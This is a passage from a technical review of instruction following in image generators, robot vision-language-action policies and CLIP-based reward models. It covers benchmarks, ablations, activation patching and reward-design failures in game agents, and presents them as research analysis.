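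The last two rows help locate the failures. Rewriting the prompts changes only the text, yet it nearly doubled GPT-Image-2.5's score for quantity, perhaps because the rewriter had already done the arithmetic. The generator could evidently draw more of these scenes than it did from the original prompts. Rewriting did not help with spatial prompts, where the score fell from 18.4 to 12.5. GPT-6 Astra writes a program that draws the picture, so counts and coordinates never pass through a text embedding. It did best on quantity and much better than the image generators on spatial prompts, though its pictures were less attractive than GPT-Image-2.5's.

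Other puzzles show the same unevenness. In *GenPuzzle* (2026), Seedream 5.0 Pro scored 96.15 on Sudoku but 2.07 on spatial generation. The best score on matchstick puzzles was 10.67. Some answers showed a true equation but had gained or lost a matchstick.

Text that specifies the layout explicitly seems to help where longer prose does not. Chen, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Properties of Text Conditioning in Visual Generation*, gave five open generators increasingly long descriptions, and all five did worse with the longest than with the shortest. They then trained a generator on structured descriptions with separate fields for each object's properties, position (as box coordinates) and relations to other objects. Quality rose as these descriptions grew longer.

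To measure what a description y adds about a picture I, they used a vision-language model to compute

Σₜ [log p(yₜ | I, y₍<t₎) − log p(yₜ | y₍<t₎)],

which is how much easier the description's content words become to predict once the model sees the picture. The measure barely changed as prose grew longer but rose as they added fields. Across 15 training conditions, the generator's final loss fell roughly in a straight line as it rose. A user who types one sentence does not supply these fields, so a language model has to fill them in, and its guesses become another possible source of error.

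### Several constraints at once

Prompts get harder as they combine more conditions. In *Imag-Eval*, Mohamed Serouis and Jaramillo Duque (2026) varied the number of objects separately from the number of requirements on colour, size, position, emotion and written text. They conclude that the number of requirements and the number of objects each one applies to matter more than the length of the prompt. When prompts combined all the skills, Gemini 3.1 Flash did best on four of seven measures, but not on counting. Of its pictures, 32% had faults such as extra limbs or floating objects.

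Vatsa, Bharati and Singh (2026), in *Right Looks, Wrong Reasons*, argue that the conditions interfere with one another. Their survey mostly covers earlier generators, including DALL-E 3, SDXL and Stable Diffusion 3. They compare the probability F of meeting all the conditions with the product of the separate success rates for counting, spatial relations and negation:

ρ = F / (F_count · F_space · F_neg).

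If each of the three rates is 70% and the conditions are independent, the product is 34.3%. A ρ of 0.58 lowers the result to about 20%. These numbers are illustrative, not measured. Accuracy can fall on longer lists of conditions even without interference, since ten independent conditions that are each met 95% of the time are all met only about 60% of the time. An auditor has to measure the separate rates on comparable prompts before concluding that ρ is below 1.

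The survey's further conclusion that scaling and current methods cannot close the gap now looks too strong for single spatial relations, given the rise in GenEval's position scores. Generators still struggle to meet combined conditions in one attempt, but even older ones can do so when their images are checked and edited. *Structural Self-Teaching for Compositional Generation in Unified Multimodal Models* (2026) obtained a correct picture for each of the 800 prompts in GenEval2, a newer test that combines three to ten objects, attributes and relations. The researchers generated candidates with GPT-Image-1 and Nano Banana, then used the same two models to edit those that met only some of the conditions.

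## Testing whether a robot policy uses the instruction it receives

A robot may put the cup on the wrong side of the plate even when the instruction's embedding clearly specifies the correct side. The fault is then in the policy, and a better encoder will not help. Many current robot policies fail this way, largely because of the demonstrations they learn from.

### How a vision-language-action model produces movements

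A vision-language-action model is a robot policy built on a model that already handles pictures and text. It takes in camera images, an instruction and the state of the robot's joints, and outputs a short sequence of movements. Most of the research below uses two such models, π0.5 from the company Physical Intelligence and GR00T N1.7 from Nvidia.

*Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (Wulff and Cangelosi, 2026) describes policies built from two networks. A vision-language model processes the images and the instruction, and a second network, the action expert, turns random noise into movements. The action expert (the reader) receives the images and words only through the first network's internal vectors (the channel).

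Both models learn by imitation. Let a₁ be a demonstrated movement, a₀ random noise and aₜ = (1 − t)a₀ + ta₁ a mixture of the two. The action expert learns to predict a₁ − a₀ from the mixture, the images and the instruction. The loss depends only on how closely the prediction matches a₁ − a₀, so a policy that predicts it equally well without using the instruction has the same loss.

### When the scene gives the task away

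People who collect robot data usually set up a scene and record one task in it many times. *LangForce* (Lian, Yu and colleagues, 2026) points out that a cabinet in the picture then almost always appears with the instruction "open the cabinet". The policy can infer the task from the picture, so the instruction adds little.

To see how little, let S be the scene, X the instruction and A the demonstrated action. The lowest average log loss is H(A | S) for a policy that ignores the instruction and H(A | S, X) for one that reads it. Reading therefore lowers the loss by at most

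H(A | S) − H(A | S, X) = I(X; A | S) ≤ H(X | S),

where H(X | S) is the uncertainty about the instruction that remains once the scene is known. If each scene always comes with the same instruction, this is zero. If a scene comes with "left" 95% of the time and "right" 5%, reading can save at most 0.29 bits. With ten equally common tasks in one scene, the limit rises to 3.3 bits.

When the instruction adds no information, a policy that reads the words and one that ignores them fit the data equally well, so the data do not determine which one training produces. Lian and colleagues' conclusion that a model cannot learn any dependence on the instruction in this case is therefore too strong. Other features of the data do favour reliance on the images. Lin, Du and colleagues (2026) note in *LA4VLA* that a demonstration can contain hundreds or thousands of images but usually has only one instruction,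 and that image tokens often outnumber word tokens by ten or a hundred to one.

A second shortcut is to rely on the instruction and ignore the scene. If "put the bowl on the plate" always comes with the plate in the same spot, a policy can memorise one movement for that sentence and repeat it without locating the plate. To detect both shortcuts, an auditor has to change the instruction and the scene one at a time.

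Driving models show similar symptoms. *Language2Drive* (2026) reports that many successful requests had no successful counterpart, and that some opposite instructions produced nearly the same path. It notes that controlled comparisons are still needed to determine how much of this comes from scene shortcuts.

The table lists five tests, starting with the cheapest to interpret, and what a typical result rules out.

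| Test | Result | What the result rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the instruction | Success stays high | That a high score on these tasks proves instruction following |
| Replace it with a task number | Success stays high | That these tasks require the meaning of the words |
| Request another object in the same scene | The robot goes to the original object | That the instruction controls the choice |
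| Probe for the requested object | The probe finds it | That the encoder lost the request |
| Patch internal activations | The action changes | That those activations have no influence on the action |

### Removing the instruction

Lian and colleagues trained a vision-language-action model twice, once with instructions and once without. On 24 tasks from RoboCasa, a simulated kitchen benchmark, the version trained with instructions succeeded 47.8% of the time, compared with 44.6% for the version trained without them.

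They repeated the comparison on LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks from Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2023). Three of its suites vary the positions of objects, the objects themselves and the goal, respectively, and a fourth has longer tasks. The table gives success rates in per cent.

| LIBERO suite | With language | Without language |
|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 97.8 | 90.2 |
| Object | 98.8 | 99.6 |
| Long | 92.0 | 86.0 |
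| Goal | 97.4 | 9.8 |

LIBERO-Goal uses the same objects in the same places for all ten of its tasks. Without an instruction, a policy can't tell which task to do, so its average success rate can be at most 1/10. The model scored very close to that. In *Compact Robot Policies Need Fine-Grained Visual Representations*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) found almost the same drop with a much smaller policy, from 95.8% to 9.2%. On RoboTwin 2.0, a two-armed benchmark where the scene identifies the task, removing language raised their policy's success rate by about 2.7 points.

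Training a policy without language shows whether a benchmark requires instructions. A policy trained with instructions may use them even when the benchmark doesn't require them. To find out whether it does, an auditor has to change the trained policy's input.

Jiang and colleagues did this with four policies: π0.5, GR00T N1.7, and two "world-action models", FastWAM and LingBot-VA, which also learn to predict future video. They replaced each instruction with a random sentence, such as "Please inspect the rusty balloon carefully", and measured how often the robot still completed the original task. On LIBERO-Goal, success fell from at least 97% to between 4.0% and 12.0%. On LIBERO-Object, it fell from at least 98% to between 49.2% and 87.0%. The policies evidently respond to language, and they depend on it most when the scene alone doesn't determine the task. Part of the drop may occur because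 the sentences are strange, as with blank frames in a video test.

When Jiang and colleagues replaced only the nouns, success on LIBERO-Object stayed between 83.4% and 96.6%. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because they replaced only nouns from a list of 45, which includes "basket" but neither "ketchup" nor "milk". The altered version of "pick up the ketchup and place it in the basket" would still have named the correct object to pick up.

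### Replacing the instruction with a task number

Liu, Zhu and colleagues ran this test when they introduced LIBERO. Their robot learned the ten LIBERO-Long tasks one after another, and a frozen language encoder turned each task's description into a single vector. In one version, they gave BERT, the encoder, a string such as "Task 5" instead of the description.

Task numbers worked as well as the descriptions. Average success while learning each new task was 0.50 with task numbers, 0.48 with BERT's embeddings of the descriptions, 0.52 with CLIP's and 0.46 with GPT-2's. None of these differences was statistically significant. On a measure that also counts how well the robot remembered earlier tasks, the scores were 0.33, 0.32, 0.35 and 0.30, in the same order.

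Liu, Zhu and colleagues suggest that the sentence embeddings act as bags of words that only tell the tasks apart. The experiment cannot show this, because if the policy needed only a label, a perfect embedding would have done no better. The robot was tested on the same ten tasks it had trained on, so it never had to work out what a new sentence meant. It may hardly have needed the label either, since a later model without any language reached 86.0% on the same suite. The result does show that success on these tasks is no test of whether a policy uses the meaning of its instructions.

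A label is also of little use for instructions about how to act. *Do VLAs Really Follow Instructions?* (2026) distinguishes these from instructions about what to do, and describes a way to test whether a policy uses them. After a failed attempt, the robot tries again with a correction, with the reverse of that correction, or with the same wording and a different random seed. If the reversed correction helps as much as the true one, the improvement did not come from the correction's content.

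### Requesting another object in the same scene

The most direct test is to keep the scene the same and change which object the instruction names. Jiang and colleagues did this in ten LIBERO-Object scenes, each with the original target and five other objects. They kept the starting positions fixed and changed only the object's name in the instruction, for example from ketchup to milk. Every alternative was visible and within reach, and all the objects had appeared in training. They ran the same test on real robots with π0.5 and GR00T N1.7, in six scenes with six objects each.

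They recorded which object the robot made a committed approach to and whether it completed the task with that object. The table gives percentages of trials.

| Setting and policy | Approached requested object | Completed with it | Approached original object | Completed with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation, π0.5 | 13.0 | 11.5 | 86.5 | 69.5 |
| Simulation, GR00T N1.7 | 1.3 | 0.5 | 96.5 | 90.9 |
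| Simulation, FastWAM | 0.5 | 0.0 | 98.3 | 95.0 |
| Simulation, LingBot-VA | 1.8 | 1.3 | 96.3 | 84.4 |
| Real robot, π0.5 | 10.8 | 5.8 | 80.8 | 74.2 |
| Real robot, GR00T N1.7 | 4.2 | 3.3 | 94.2 | 90.8 |

A robot that picked one of the six objects at random would approach the requested one in about 17% of trials, and all four policies did worse. The robots usually approached the wrong object and then handled it competently, so clumsiness cannot explain the result. Learning to predict video did not help. The two world-action models were about as likely to approach the original object as GR00T N1.7, and more likely than π0.5.

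*LangGap* (Hou and Zhao, 2026) also changed other parts of the instruction. It tested π0.5 on 40 original LIBERO tasks and 59 new ones that start from the same scenes. π0.5's success rate was 93.8% on the original tasks and 21.4% on the new ones.

| What the new instruction changed | Tasks | Success (%) |
|---|---|---|
| The object to move | 38 | 29.3 |
| The destination | 13 | 0.0 |
| The description of which bowl to take | 5 | 11.0 |
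| The action, from moving a bowl to opening a drawer | 3 | 31.7 |

The third row comes closest to testing "left" and "right". It includes changes such as replacing "the bowl to the right of the ramekin" with "the bowl to the right of the plate". Nine of its 11 successes came from a single task, so the average is weak evidence about spatial language in general.

Hou and Zhao conclude that π0.5 largely ignores instructions, but they measured only completed tasks. If the instruction named the stove, a robot that turned towards it and then dropped the bowl would count as a failure, just like one that went to the plate. Hou and Zhao and Jiang and colleagues both tested π0.5 on new objects in LIBERO-Object, but the success rate was 37.7% in the first study and 11.5% in the second. The choice of tasks may explain part of the gap.

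*InstructMove* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) scores choosing an object separately from handling it. A robot earns half a point for reaching the requested object and half for lifting it. Each scene contains at least two objects that the robot could pick up, but only one fits the instruction. In the spatial tasks, both candidates are the same kind of object, and "left of" and "right of" always refer to the robot's viewpoint.

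After training on balanced examples of such scenes, π0.5 was the best of four policies at reaching the right object by category or attribute, and it did nearly as well with categories left out of that training. GR00T N1.7 reached the right object relatively often but rarely lifted it, so a single success rate would have made its trouble with gripping look like a failure to understand the instruction. The contrast with the LIBERO results also suggests that π0.5 can use object names when its training examples depend on them.

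Lin and colleagues ran the reverse test, keeping the instruction fixed and changing the picture. They trained a small vision-language-action model on short movements such as "transport the object horizontally to the left". With the usual picture, the arm moved in the right general direction in 98% of 100 cases. This fell to 63% without a picture and to 35% with a picture from a movement in the opposite direction, where a random direction would give 50%. The instruction named the direction in every case, so the words were sufficient, but the picture had more influence. The result with the conflicting picture is better evidence of this than the result with no picture, because a missing picture is unfamiliar input.

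### Probing for the requested object

If a robot reaches for the ketchup when asked for milk, the auditor still has to check whether the policy encoded "milk". Jiang and colleagues trained linear probes to identify the requested object from the averaged vectors of the instruction tokens inside π0.5 and GR00T N1.7. The probes were almost perfect on held-out data, in simulation and on the real-robot scenes, before and after the policies' final training.

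This result shows that information about the named object reaches the probed layers. The test is easy to pass, however, because the instruction contains the object's name and a probe can succeed by recognising the word. The result would be the same even if the policy could not tell which object on the table was the milk. It also doesn't show whether those layers encode harder distinctions, such as left and right, which need their own probes with the controls described for counting.

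To see whether the words reached the action expert, the researchers read its intermediate predictions of the movement at each layer. Random sentences changed these predictions most, followed by requests for another visible object, then nouns for absent objects. Requesting another visible object therefore had some effect on the computation. But the researchers measured only the size of the change, not its direction, so they could not tell whether the planned movement shifted towards the milk.

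They also estimated how much each type of input contributes to the action expert through attention. For every input token, they added up the vectors it passes to the action tokens across all layers and heads, then compared the lengths of the totals. The table gives the instruction's percentage share.

| Policy | LIBERO | RoboTwin 2.0 | Real robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 25.6–27.9 | about 1.7 | 9.7 |
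| GR00T N1.7 | 18.5–23.4 | about 12 | 13.5 |

A small share can be enough to select an object, although Jiang and colleagues describe these contributions as weak. Their results suggest that the share is a poor guide to behaviour. On the real robot, GR00T had the larger share but followed the new request less often. On RoboTwin, random sentences cut π0.5's success from 72.8% to 48.9%, even though the instruction's share was only 1.7%.

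In one example, the researchers changed the request from tomato sauce to BBQ sauce, but the attention from the target word stayed on the tomato sauce, which the robot then picked up. They also split π0.5's instruction vectors into 12 components and measured how much of each component's variation came from the scene and how much from the requested object. The final training shifted all 12 components towards the scene in every layer analysed from the second onward. The object's name could still be recovered from the vectors, but it had become less prominent in them.

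Jiang and colleagues say that the attention pattern and the reorganised vectors accompany the failure but do not establish its cause. To test for a cause, an auditor has to change the vectors and see what the robot does.

### Patching internal activations

Activation patching does this by copying part of one run of a model into another. The auditor runs the model once with the correct instruction (the clean run) and once with an altered one (the corrupted run). Then the auditor repeats the corrupted run, but replaces the activations at one layer ℓ with those from the clean run. If M is the error in the predicted movement, the effect of the layer is

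M(corrupted run with clean activations at ℓ) − M(corrupted run).

A large effect means that the layer carries information that matters for the movement.

Wulff and Cangelosi applied the method to the action experts of π0.5 and GR00T N1.7, using 10,000 moments from LIBERO's long tasks. They altered the instructions in five ways: using synonyms, using more general words ("fruit" for "apple"), reversing directions ("the right plate" for "the left plate"), naming objects absent from the scene, and deleting the text. In GR00T, reversing directions had the largest effects, mostly in the early layers, and deleting the text mattered most in the late layers. Naming an absent object had almost the same effect as using a synonym.

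A scene shortcut would produce that combination. If only one sensible object is on the table, naming it adds little, but if there are two plates, the word "left" is needed to determine where the mug goes. The policies may have learned to use the words that gave them information they could not get from the scene. Wulff and Cangelosi did not test this explanation, and they measured every prediction against the original demonstration. As they note, their results show that language influences the movement, but not that the models interpret it correctly.

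Their results for π0.5 are less reliable. Exact patching needs a separate run for each layer, so they first used attribution patching, which estimates the effects of all layers from gradients, and then checked some layers with exact patching. The two methods agreed closely for GR00T (a correlation of 0.946) but were almost unrelated for π0.5 (0.089). In several of π0.5's layers, the estimated effect for reversed directions was close to zero, while the exact effect was strong and had the opposite sign. An auditor can use attribution patching to choose which layers to examine, but should base conclusions on exact patching.

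### Instructions that retrieve familiar movements

In the tests by Jiang and colleagues, the scene seemed to determine the robot's movement. Chen, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories*, found that the instruction can also determine the movement and still produce the wrong one. They labelled what the robot did in 381 attempts by π0.5 at altered LIBERO tasks. In 52% of attempts it repeated the original task, and in 15% it carried out another task from its training. It followed the new requirement, at least approximately, in 27%, and moved incoherently in only 4%. A second person labelled 117 of the attempts and mostly agreed with the first labels.

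The switches to another training task occurred mainly in LIBERO-Goal, where all ten tasks share a scene. Nothing else had changed, so the new wording must have caused them. For instance, when asked to put a plate on the cabinet, π0.5 could instead place the bowl as it usually did.

The robot adjusted when the researchers moved the target by 10 cm, so it was not replaying fixed coordinates. When they swapped the target with another object, it often went to the place where the target used to be. In nine trials they did both, and each time the robot followed the wrong object to its new position.

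Chen, Hou and colleagues call this a failure to bind the instruction to the scene. In their simplest model, the policy finds the training instruction most similar to the new one and performs the matching movement. That model does not fit the results of Jiang and colleagues, in which the robot took the ketchup even though "milk" was a familiar word. Both studies fit a broader version, in which the policy selects a familiar movement using whichever cues identified it in training, then uses the camera to carry it out. Only the instruction identifies the task in LIBERO-Goal, whereas the scene also identifies it in LIBERO-Object, and there the policy appears to follow the scene when the two conflict.

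To find where the selection happens, the researchers examined the vectors that π0.5's action expert reads from the vision-language model. For 45 attempts in which the robot had switched to another training task, they kept the image fixed and computed these vectors for all ten training instructions. In 34 cases, the closest match was the task that the robot performed. Comparing the wording of the instructions identified that task in only 22 cases.

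They then replaced π0.5's vectors while the robot was moving, using ones computed from a different task's first image and instruction. The arm ended up nearer to that task's object in 109 of 200 simulated attempts, compared with none of 200 controls. With GR00T N1.7, it did so in 121 of 200. Neither policy completed the other task, which is unsurprising because the frozen vectors kept it from using the live camera image.

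This experiment shows that the vectors steer the arm, but the patch contained another scene's image as well as another instruction. A smaller experiment kept the image fixed and changed only the instruction used to compute the vectors, for a single prediction. The planned movement shifted towards the patched task's demonstration (an average cosine of 0.44, against 0.18 for other tasks). The instruction can therefore affect the movement, even though the policy often selects the wrong one.

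### Training a policy to use the words

Some remedies rework existing demonstrations. Lian and colleagues compare a policy that reads the instruction with a branch that sees only the images, and add a training term meant to reward actions that reveal which instruction was given. On SimplerEnv, a set of simulated tasks unlike the training scenes, the method raised the average success rate from 55.2% to 66.5%. A version with the same extra input tokens but without the new training reached 57.5%. On RoboCasa, the success rate rose from 47.8% to 52.6%. A real robot arm that had to pick up one of four vegetables succeeded in 97 of 120 trials, up from 71.

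The gains are substantial, but the explanation for them is doubtful. The new term is

log p(X | S, Q) − log p(X | S),

where Q stands for action vectors that the model computes from the images alone. The researchers block the training signal from the second part. What remains rewards the model for predicting the instruction from the images, and nothing in it directly makes the movement depend on the words. It may help by preserving the vision-language model's command of language, which ordinary robot training damaged in their tests. Repeating the same-scene test before and after training would show whether instruction following improved.

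Lin and colleagues cut existing demonstrations into 33,000 short movements, paired each with a description such as "move downward", and trained their model on these pairs without any images. When they combined this with ordinary pretraining, the model averaged 83.3% success on real tasks, 45 percentage points higher than with no pretraining. On LIBERO, where there was less room to improve, the gain was 3.4 points. Task success can rise for many reasons, so these figures are also indirect evidence about whether the model uses language.

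New demonstrations that show several tasks in the same scene can remove the shortcut. Hou and Zhao recorded about 150 demonstrations for each of 16 new tasks in LIBERO's scenes. Training π0.5 on one new task raised its success on that task from 3.75% to 90%, which could be pure memorisation. Training on five new tasks and one original task raised success on the five from 0% to 28%, but success on them reached only 4% when all 40 original tasks were included.

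Hou and Zhao interpret their results as a basic limit on how well such models learn varied instructions, but their experimental setup may be a simpler explanation. They used the same number of training steps with and without the 40 original tasks, so adding those tasks left fewer steps for the new ones. In most of the added scenes, the model could still identify the task from the scene alone. They also updated only a small set of added weights and tested each task 10 times. Longer training with several tasks in every scene would be a fairer test.

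Chen, Hou and colleagues addressed the second shortcut, in which the instruction alone predicts the movement. They created pairs of demonstrations with the same instruction but different layouts, often by mirroring a scene, and trained on both members of a pair in the same update. In simulation, this raised π0.5's success after objects swapped places from 36% to 59%. On a real arm, they compared 400 demonstrations in one layout with 400 across four. Success at new positions was 3 out of 40 with one layout, 30 with four, and 35 with four layouts and paired training, so most of the gain came from varying the layout.

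One version of the method failed because it mirrored scenes from front to back, which changed the required movement but left the main objects in similar parts of the picture. The original and mirrored scenes looked nearly alike, and success on the ordinary tasks fell from 94% to 24%. Mirroring from left to right, or shifting the objects as well, made the two layouts look different and avoided the problem.

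The pairs helped much less when the instruction asked for a new target or goal, where average success rose from 21% to 28%. The improvement depended on what the demonstrations had varied. With a new destination, the trained policy wrongly completed the original placement in 3 of 30 trials, down from 29. With a new object, it still picked up the bowl, because every instruction in that suite had named the bowl. A policy that has to obey "left" and "right" will probably need demonstrations of both in the same scene, and of each in several layouts.

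## Training against a score that cannot see the distinction

A robot can learn by trial and error instead of from demonstrations. In reinforcement learning, it receives a number called the reward at each step and adjusts its policy to make actions that lead to a higher total reward more likely. Writing a reward by hand for every instruction takes a lot of work, so some builders use a borrowed encoder to score how similar the camera image is to the goal text, and use that score as the reward. An audit then has to cover this score as well as the policy's own encoder.

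### Turning an encoder into a reward

Rocamonde, Montesinos and colleagues (2023), in *Vision-Language Models Are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning*, used CLIP in this way without retraining it. Let g be the embedding of the goal text, such as "a humanoid robot kneeling", and s the embedding of the current image, both scaled to length one. The reward for the step is their cosine similarity,

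R(s) = s·g.

A collision in either encoder spoils this reward. If the image encoder gives the same embedding to a cup on the left and a cup on the right, both outcomes earn the same reward. If the text encoder gives the same embedding to the two instructions, each outcome earns the same reward whichever instruction the user gave.

Much of an image's embedding reflects things that have nothing to do with the goal, such as the floor. To reduce their influence, Rocamonde and colleagues added a second text, the baseline, which describes the scene without the goal ("a humanoid robot"). Let b be its embedding and p(s) the point nearest to s on the line through b and g. The goal-baseline reward is

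R(s) = 1 − ½ ‖α p(s) + (1 − α) s − g‖²,

where α, between 0 and 1, sets the strength of the correction. At α = 0 this equals s·g. At α = 1 it depends on the image only through s·g − s·b, the difference between the two texts' scores. With the baseline "a cup next to a plate" and the goal "a cup to the left of a plate", all that counts is what the change of wording adds to the embedding. If that addition is unrelated to the side in the picture, the correction discards the useful part of the score and keeps the useless part.

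### Teaching a humanoid with one sentence

Rocamonde and colleagues trained a simulated humanoid on eight postures, using one sentence for each and α = 0. One of the researchers watched 100 recordings per posture and counted a recording as a success if the humanoid held the posture for at least half the time. The success rate was 100% for kneeling, sitting in the lotus position, standing up, raising the arms and doing the splits, 64% for hands on hips, and 0% for crossing the arms and standing on one leg.

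The robot's round feet may make standing on one leg impossible. For the other two failures, Rocamonde and colleagues suggest that CLIP cannot distinguish each posture from ordinary standing. If so, a robot that is only standing earns nearly the full reward for "arms crossed", and moving its arms would add little.

Success at kneeling depended heavily on how the simulation looked. It was 36% with the simulator's original colours, 91% with more realistic ones, and 100% with a better camera position as well. Model size mattered even more. The robot learned to kneel with only the largest of four CLIP models, succeeding 100% of the time, against 0% with each of the others. The researchers also measured the distance between each model's reward and human labels, which here equals √((1 − ρ)/2), where ρ is the correlation between reward and label. This distance shrank smoothly as the models grew,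 although success jumped from 0% to 100%. A reward can therefore improve for some time without visibly changing what the robot learns.

Rocamonde and colleagues expect larger models to remove most of the remaining limits. That is plausible for postures, but none of the eight tasks required telling left from right or judging the relation between two objects. Kamath and colleagues found that more computation did not reduce OpenCLIP's errors on spatial questions, so success at kneeling is weak evidence that a larger model could judge where a cup is relative to a plate.

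### Rewards for the wrong states

In *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested such rewards in three games: Crafter, a two-dimensional survival game; Montezuma's Revenge, a hard platform game; and a MiniGrid task in which the agent must visit objects in order. Each game came with a list of instructions, such as "climb down the middle ladder". One reward scored only the latest frame against the current instruction, and another scored several recent frames.

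They fine-tuned their CLIP on recordings of expert play paired with instructions, with 80,000 pairs for Crafter and MiniGrid and about 300 for Montezuma's Revenge. They also included altered pairs as examples that should score low. The reward was therefore more likely to reflect the distinction than one from an encoder without this training.

The researchers then took matching pairs and altered one side. They played recordings backwards or put "do not" in front of instructions. They also joined two pairs, then swapped the order of the two parts on one side or cut one of them. Most of the recordings no longer fulfilled their instructions, yet the altered pairs still scored high in all three games. Huang and colleagues blame the score's reliance on shared words ("take the red pill" and "take the blue pill" are nearly the same sentence) and its insensitivity to whether the steps are complete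 and in order.

During training, agents collected rewards across large areas of the map. In Montezuma's Revenge, they earned reward for falling off cliffs. In MiniGrid, they often got rewards before reaching the goal, and sometimes reached it without getting one. The next table compares agents trained with different rewards added to the game's own. The score combines success rates on the individual instructions, and higher is better. Agents earn the novelty reward, which does not use language, for seeing something new.

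| Added reward | Montezuma | MiniGrid | Crafter |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.151 | 24.9 | 16.8 |
| Novelty | 0.174 | 55.5 | 19.7 |
| CLIP, latest frame | 0.142 | 12.4 | 9.4 |
| CLIP, several frames | 0.150 | 19.4 | 10.8 |
| CLIP, latest frame, and novelty | 0.176 | 17.3 | 10.4 |
| CLIP, several frames, and novelty | 0.178 | 30.9 | 11.8 |

Without the novelty reward, agents trained with the CLIP rewards did worse than agents with no added reward in MiniGrid and Crafter, and no better in Montezuma's Revenge. In MiniGrid, adding the CLIP rewards to the novelty reward also removed much of its benefit. Part of the loss in Crafter happened instead because the fixed list of instructions did not cover emergencies such as a zombie attack.

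Ordinary validation did not predict these failures. About 98% of the held-out Crafter recordings that the fine-tuned reward accepted were correct. Huang and colleagues attribute the gap to differences between expert recordings and the situations a learning agent gets into.

### False rewards and missing rewards

A reward signal can fail by rewarding a wrong outcome (a false positive) or by not rewarding a correct one (a false negative). To compare the two, Huang and colleagues computed rewards from the game coordinates in Montezuma's Revenge, which avoids encoder errors. In one experiment, they either deleted a share of the correct rewards or added small false ones over the same share of the map. The false rewards lowered the final score more than the deletions did.

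A second experiment covered three rooms of the game. The "near target" reward gave the agent a small amount whenever it came close to the correct place, even while falling past it. The "any order" reward gave credit for later instructions even if the agent had skipped earlier ones. The middle column shows total reward over all of training, so it is higher when the agent learns faster.

| Added rewards | Reward over training | Reached the exit (%) |
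|---|---|---|
| None | all failed | 0 |
| Correct | 0.287 | 100 |
| Novelty | 0.550 | 100 |
| Novelty and correct | 0.608 | 100 |
| Novelty and near target | 0.183 | 73.3 |
| Novelty and any order | 0.051 | 16.7 |

With the "any order" reward, agents kept trying to follow the last instruction, "walk left to the door", without first fetching the key. Most never learned that completing every step would earn more reward.

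The researchers treat the agent with only the novelty reward as one whose instruction rewards are all missing, and conclude that false rewards do more harm than missing ones. That conclusion holds when the agent has another reason to explore. Without the novelty reward, removing the correct rewards lowered success from 100% to 0%, so missing rewards can be just as damaging.

Their theoretical argument has a similar limit. It treats the added reward as an estimate of how much reward the agent can still expect. If the estimate is suitably pessimistic, a known formula bounds the resulting error. If it is too high anywhere, the bound includes a term that can grow as the agent seeks out more overrated states. A looser bound means the error could be larger, but doesn't show that it will be. Estimates that are too low also increase part of the bound.

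The usual way of giving such rewards makes false positives worse. In the procedure that Huang and colleagues started from, the agent received the similarity score at every step until its total for the current instruction reached 2.0, when the system moved on to the next one. An agent that stayed in a wrong state scoring 0.5 would therefore complete the instruction in four steps. A score that does not depend on which side the cup is on gives a false positive whenever the cup is on the wrong side.

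### Paying once, and paying less for common events

The proposed fix, BiMI, pays for an instruction only once, and only when the score passes a high threshold q. It also subtracts p, the share of recent steps on which the score passed the threshold for that instruction:

r = max(1[score ≥ q] − p, 0),

where the bracket is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. If the score for "climb the ladder" passed on 30% of recent steps, the payment is 0.7. The researchers set q from recordings known to be correct, with the aim that at least 90% of correct recordings should pass.

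| Added reward | Montezuma | MiniGrid | Crafter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latest frame, paid once | 0.137 | 31.2 | 10.7 |
| Latest frame, full BiMI | 0.162 | 37.5 | 7.95 |
| Latest frame, full BiMI and novelty | 0.267 | 57.7 | 11.0 |
| Several frames, paid once | 0.151 | 29.7 | 11.1 |
| Several frames, full BiMI | 0.156 | 33.6 | 9.42 |
| Several frames, full BiMI and novelty | 0.279 | 56.2 | 13.1 |

Huang and colleagues report average improvements of 67% for the single-frame reward and 22% for the other. Nearly all of the improvement comes from MiniGrid, where the original rewards had done badly. In Crafter, subtracting p lowered the scores because it penalised actions the agent has to repeat, such as drinking water. BiMI with novelty did much better than novelty alone in Montezuma's Revenge, about as well in MiniGrid and clearly worse in Crafter.

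BiMI cannot restore a distinction that the score does not capture. If pictures of cups on the left and cups on the right have the same distribution of scores, a threshold that accepts 90% of the correct pictures will also accept 90% of the wrong ones. Giving the reward only once limits how much a robot can gain from a mistake, but the mistake still counts as success.

### Later rewards, with and without CLIP

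Creus Castanver, Mohamed and colleagues (2025) tried the goal-baseline reward in *ARM-FM* on three MiniGrid tasks that involve fetching keys and opening doors, and the agent made no progress on any of them. They suggest that CLIP's weak spatial reasoning and MiniGrid's abstract images caused the failures, but they did not test either explanation. Some of the goal texts also described past events, such as having picked up both keys, which a single image may not show. An ordinary agent without the CLIP reward also failed on the two harder tasks, so the results on those tasks show that the reward did not help, but they do not show that it did harm.

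Their own method has GPT-4o, a general-purpose model from OpenAI, write a reward machine, a small program that tracks which stage of the task the agent has reached and rewards it for moving to the next. For the simplest task, the program gives 0.2 for picking up the key, 0.3 for opening the door and 1 for reaching the goal. It subtracts 0.2 if the agent loses the key before opening the door, so the agent gains nothing by picking it up repeatedly. Agents trained this way solved all the MiniGrid tasks, though in some environments a person had to correct the program. The program reads the positions of keys and doors directly from the game. A kitchen robot would need cameras and an encoder to supply the same facts, and those would need their own audit.

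CLIP rewards were still in use in 2026. Zhang, Alchaer and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Zero*, define the value of a state as

Φ(s) = 0.7 sim(image, goal text) − 0.3 sim(image, first image),

where sim is cosine similarity. The second term encourages the robot to change the scene. Before training, they checked this value on six simulated episodes, with four pictures each from the start of the task to its completion. It rose on 13 of 18 steps from one picture to the next, and between the first and last picture in all six episodes. If each step were a coin toss, 13 or more would come out right about 5% of the time.

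The second term makes this check easier to pass than it looks. The first picture is identical to itself, so it receives the full penalty of 0.3, and any visible change reduces the penalty. Six of the 18 steps start from that picture, as do all six comparisons of first and last. A robot that moved the cup to the wrong side would get the same reduction. When Zhang and colleagues added their reward to a hand-written one, a four-legged robot learned to reach a target faster, but the hand-written reward already specified the correct outcome.

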